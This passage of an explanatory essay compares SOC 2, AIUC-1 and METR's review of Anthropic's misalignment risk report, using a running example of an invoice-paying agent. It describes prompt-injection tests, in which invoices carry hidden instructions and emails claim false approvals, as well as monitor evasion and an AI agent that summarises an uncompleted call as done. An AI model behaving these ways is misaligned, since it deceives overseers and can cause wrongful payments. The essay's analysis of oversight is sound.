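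Other evidence supports the sceptics. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weaknesses beforehand. Prosecutors have also struggled to apply the criminal penalties to chief executives. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification provision, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

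The market access rule is at least fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises an SEC estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on complying, plus some hardware and software. The total for the industry is about $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in one morning, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every ten years. But the estimate covers the controls and reviews as well as the certificate, and Knight's case suggests that most of the benefit comes from the controls.

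A signature therefore seems worth requiring when the signatory must attach test results and has the authority to stop the system. Otherwise, it mostly adds another document. The penalties also have to favour honesty about exceptions, such as the missed call on 9 March. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found the opposite among companies that had corrected their accounts. Lawsuits and management departures were more likely at those that had disclosed their weak controls beforehand than at those that had not.

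## Outside attestation: SOC 2, AIUC-1 and METR's review of Anthropic

The finance director who signs for the payment agent's controls also approved the agent and depends on it every day. An outside auditor has less to lose from finding a way around those controls. An independent attestation also helps people who can't inspect the system themselves. If a software firm sold the same agent to 300 manufacturers and each spent two days examining the firm's controls, the work would take 600 days. Producing one report that they all trusted would take far less time.

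An outside auditor may not know more than the director, though. The company usually decides what the auditor can see and often pays for the audit.

### SOC 2: an accountant's report on a supplier

American companies commonly ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accounting firm issues it under the standards of the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA. The supplier describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and the accountant gives an opinion. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. Suppliers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the report gives an opinion, which can be favourable, qualified or adverse.

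A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The accountant might read the new-account rule on 31 March, confirm that the gate is running it, and conclude that it would hold a payment to an unfamiliar account. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. The accountant would sample payments from April to September and check that the gate held those to new accounts. If the supplier switched the rule off on 1 April, the type 1 report would still be accurate, and only the type 2 work would expose the change.

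A type 2 report lists each test and any deviations. Customers should read that list as well as the opinion, because the opinion can be favourable despite a few deviations. The report also goes out of date, and suppliers often cover the gap before the next one with their own "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed.

Customers can learn much less from SOC 2 about an agent's judgment. An agent could pay fake invoices all year even if the supplier's passwords, backups and software updates were in order. The criteria set aims and the supplier picks the controls, so two favourable reports can describe very different protections. The supplier also picks which categories the report covers, and may leave out processing integrity, which includes mistakes in reading invoices. It may also exclude the company that provides the language model, in which case customers need separate evidence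 about that company. The accountant assumes that customers maintain their own controls, such as removing a supervisor who has left from the list of approvers.

### AIUC-1: a standard for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote its standard, AIUC-1, to fill this gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that agents need their own standard partly because a one-off risk assessment can't keep up with behaviour that changes with context and available tools.

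AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026). arc42's *AIUC-1* lists the areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Accountability includes audit trails, logging and human oversight "for all agent actions". A workable reading is that someone must be able to trace every action and step in where the risk calls for it, because requiring approval of every action would put the payments supervisor back to clicking through routine invoices.

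AIUC-1's logging requirements are more concrete. AERF, a draft format for signed records of agents' actions, paraphrases one of them: the log should capture the agent's calls to other services and its attempts to log in or gain permission, and an auditor should be able to detect from it when the agent crossed a boundary. AERF covers part of what AIUC-1 requires. It records the tool, the agent and the time, but only a fingerprint of the details the agent gave the tool. An auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that a payment was for $8,200 if someone supplied that figure, but couldn't recover the figure from it, so the company would also have to keep the details.

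AIUC-1 goes further than SOC 2 in testing the agent itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes it as combining independent assurance with continuous adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. For the payment agent, they might send invoices with hidden instructions or emails claiming the finance director has already approved a new account, tests that SOC 2 doesn't require an accountant to run.

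Retesting matters because the supplier may replace the model soon after a test. AIUC also reviews the standard every quarter, and the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. A customer comparing two certificates therefore needs to know which version of the standard applied and which version of the agent the testers attacked.

Firms other than AIUC can audit companies against AIUC-1. Schellman, a large SOC 2 auditor, was the first firm accredited to do so, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to earn the certificate. As with SOC 2, the company being audited pays the auditor. Aguardic credits the standard to a group of more than 100 corporate security chiefs, with technical contributors from organisations including Cisco, Stanford and Anthropic. But arc42 cautions that one small company drives it as a commercial initiative.

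Insurance might correct some of the incentives. AgentCertified reports that AIUC-1 was the first published standard to link an agent's audit results to the price of insurance, and that ElevenLabs took out the first such policy in February 2026. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to want strict audits, while a SOC 2 auditor's client may not. This works only if whoever sets the standard also bears the losses, because a firm that earned fees from certificates while other insurers paid the claims would gain from a weaker standard.

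Nobody can yet tell from the certificate alone whether certified agents cause smaller losses. AIUC has urged the Financial Stability Board to encourage agent incident records that include the source of the failure, the time to detection, and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Its suggested categories include "inadequate escalation". With enough records, an insurer could compare certified agents with uncertified ones doing the same work.

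The certificate doesn't replace legal compliance either. AgentCertified argues that AIUC-1 omits several duties in the EU AI Act, including Article 14's requirements for designing human oversight. A bank could therefore hold the certificate for its credit agent and still have to show that its staff can understand, override and stop the agent.

### When software gathers the auditor's evidence

Compliance software can connect to a company's systems, collect settings and logs, match them to the criteria, and produce a finished file for the auditor. It can check all 412 of the manufacturer's payments to new accounts, while a person working from screenshots might check 25. But the auditor then depends on a file that the client's own tool put together.

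An auditor can find omitted payments by starting from the bank's list and checking it against the tool's file. If the tool omitted 21 of the 412 payments, an auditor who picked 60 from the bank's list and looked for them in the file would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Picking 60 from the file and tracing them to the bank would take the same time but reveal nothing wrong, because all 60 would be genuine. If the payment agent wrote the file itself, the proof by Zhao and colleagues would apply, and no amount of checking within the file would help.

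An AI agent that drafts the evidence can also misstate it. Asked to document the phone calls, it might summarise a supervisor's note, "will call supplier", as a completed call. An auditor who reads only the summary would accept it. The phone company's record would show whether the call was made, so the auditor should get that record directly and use the agent's summary as a guide to where to look.

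Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation, is accused of a more serious failure. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds the claim that Delve produced identical audit reports and used unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

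These allegations come from one anonymous person, and similar wording is weak evidence for them, because auditors reuse text and a password rule can be described in only so many ways. Matching test results would be stronger evidence, because two companies with different staff and systems would rarely have the same sample dates, sample sizes and exceptions.

A company's false report could hurt its customers even if they did nothing wrong. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may bear the liability and regulatory exposure. Customers can get some protection with little effort by checking that the audit firm is licensed and asking it directly whether it issued the report. They should also ask who chose the auditor. A software vendor that collects the evidence, drafts the report and recommends the auditor has an incentive to favor one who won't slow things down, even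 if everyone is honest.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 give an auditor a list of requirements to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a much broader claim. Its first part covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low for its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The February rating was "very low".

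Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Four concern misalignment. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely. It rates as low the expected harm from known misalignment, the harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment in. Two claims concern safeguards, and the last is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

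Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it in the worst case, where the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of test, and reading a company's account of its own controls comes close to that.

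METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers can't check this judgment, but it is one of the most useful results of the review because they couldn't otherwise have known that the withheld material was unfavourable.

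Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. It sent comments before publication, and in response METR made minor changes to wording and method without changing its conclusions.

### How the risk can be low when the safeguards are unproven

A rough model shows why METR could agree with the rating and reject much of the argument. A catastrophe of this kind requires a seriously misaligned model, enough capability to cause the harm, and safeguards that fail to stop it:

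risk = m × c × f

Here m is the chance that the model is seriously misaligned, c is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail. If c is 0.1% (an invented figure), the risk can't exceed 0.1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned and every safeguard fails. A reviewer who is sure about c can therefore put an upper limit on the risk without knowing m or f.

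If the next model raises c to 20%, the ceiling rises to 20%. Keeping the risk at 0.1% would require an m × f of no more than 0.5%, for example a 5% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. The company would need good evidence for both figures. A more capable model may also be better at evading monitors, so f would probably rise along with c.

The manufacturer would face the same change if its payment agent could at first pay no more than $100 and the company later raised the limit to $50,000. At the lower limit, fraud losses would be tiny even if the supervisor never phoned anyone, so the company would come to depend on the supervisor's calls without ever having tested them.

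METR had already seen this pattern in another part of Anthropic's reporting. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development, where Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models as very low. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

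A safeguard can also exist but not run on everything it should cover. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A type 1 report on the classifiers could have been favourable throughout those months. A type 2 test would have found the gap only if the auditor had sampled from all the chats, not just those that had passed through the filter. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure in the August report, but in a different section from the one METR reviewed in October.

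The conclusion about capabilities may also soon be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, a capability gap that would have taken two years to close would take one. Across METR's range, it would take between eight and eighteen months.

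### More access, and most of the evidence withheld

METR had far more access for that assessment than for the October review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

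METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review concerned another risk, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show what the extra access changed. Still, a reviewer who can see internal data is more likely to find such a problem than one who reads only the company's argument.

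The public saw much less because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the removals and list in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which they can't learn from most redacted documents, but they still can't work through METR's reasoning themselves.

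The terms for later work look better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces access for METR close to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto publication, can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and lets METR comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. One category covers information about model architectures, so published reviews may still omit important technical evidence.

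### Who counts as independent

An accountant who issues a SOC 2 report is paid by the client but must follow professional independence rules. For example, the accountant can't own shares in the client or audit their own work, and can lose their licence for breaking the rules. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research speed, apart from free use of the company's models. It also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a laboratory's fees. But METR has no professional licence that it could lose, and it needs Anthropic's permission to do this work.

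*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second objection seems more serious, because a reviewer who has a friend at the company is easy to replace, but any replacement would still need Anthropic's permission.

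METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before it was published on 1 September.

Paying an evaluator can compromise its independence. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

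A SOC 2 auditor can compare a missed phone call with a written rule, but even a perfectly independent evaluator of AI risk has no such standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR had to decide for itself what would count as adequate evidence, and another competent reviewer might have required more or less.

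### The three arrangements compared

| | SOC 2 type 2 | AIUC-1 | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Licensed accountant, paid by the client | Accredited auditor, hired by the client | Nonprofit, but Anthropic could veto publication |
| Access | The systems, records and staff in scope | The agent and evidence of its controls | Anthropic's internal risk report |
| Depth of testing | Samples of how each control operated | Attacks on the agent, as well as checks of its controls | Analysis of the argument, with no new tests |
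| Period | Usually three to twelve months | From certification onwards, with repeated tests | Models as of 15 July 2026 |
| After a bad finding | A listed deviation or a qualified opinion, and perhaps lost customers | No certificate, and perhaps dearer insurance | Public criticism |

METR's October review involved the least access and the shallowest testing of the three, although the possible harm was by far the greatest. It was also the frankest, because METR had no fixed form to follow and could explain why it agreed with Anthropic. A SOC 2 auditor who finds that the controls meet the criteria has no reason to add that the client was safe mainly because its product couldn't do much damage.

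If the manufacturer bought its payment agent from a supplier, a type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate would complement each other. The accountant could test whether the gate held payments throughout the period, and the AIUC-1 auditor could try to trick the agent into bypassing the gate. The manufacturer would still have to check its supervisors' phone calls itself, since neither auditor would examine what the supervisors do.

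A bad finding has more force if it can hold up a release or insurance coverage. The manufacturer's contract could bar the supplier from deploying a new version without a current test result, and an insurer could refuse to cover an untested agent. Much of the risk that METR reviewed comes from Anthropic's use of its models inside the company, where no customer can refuse them, and Anthropic can currently keep running a model while METR publishes objections to it. Anthropic could build a release gate like the one Deloitte proposes and require an outside evaluator's approval to open it.
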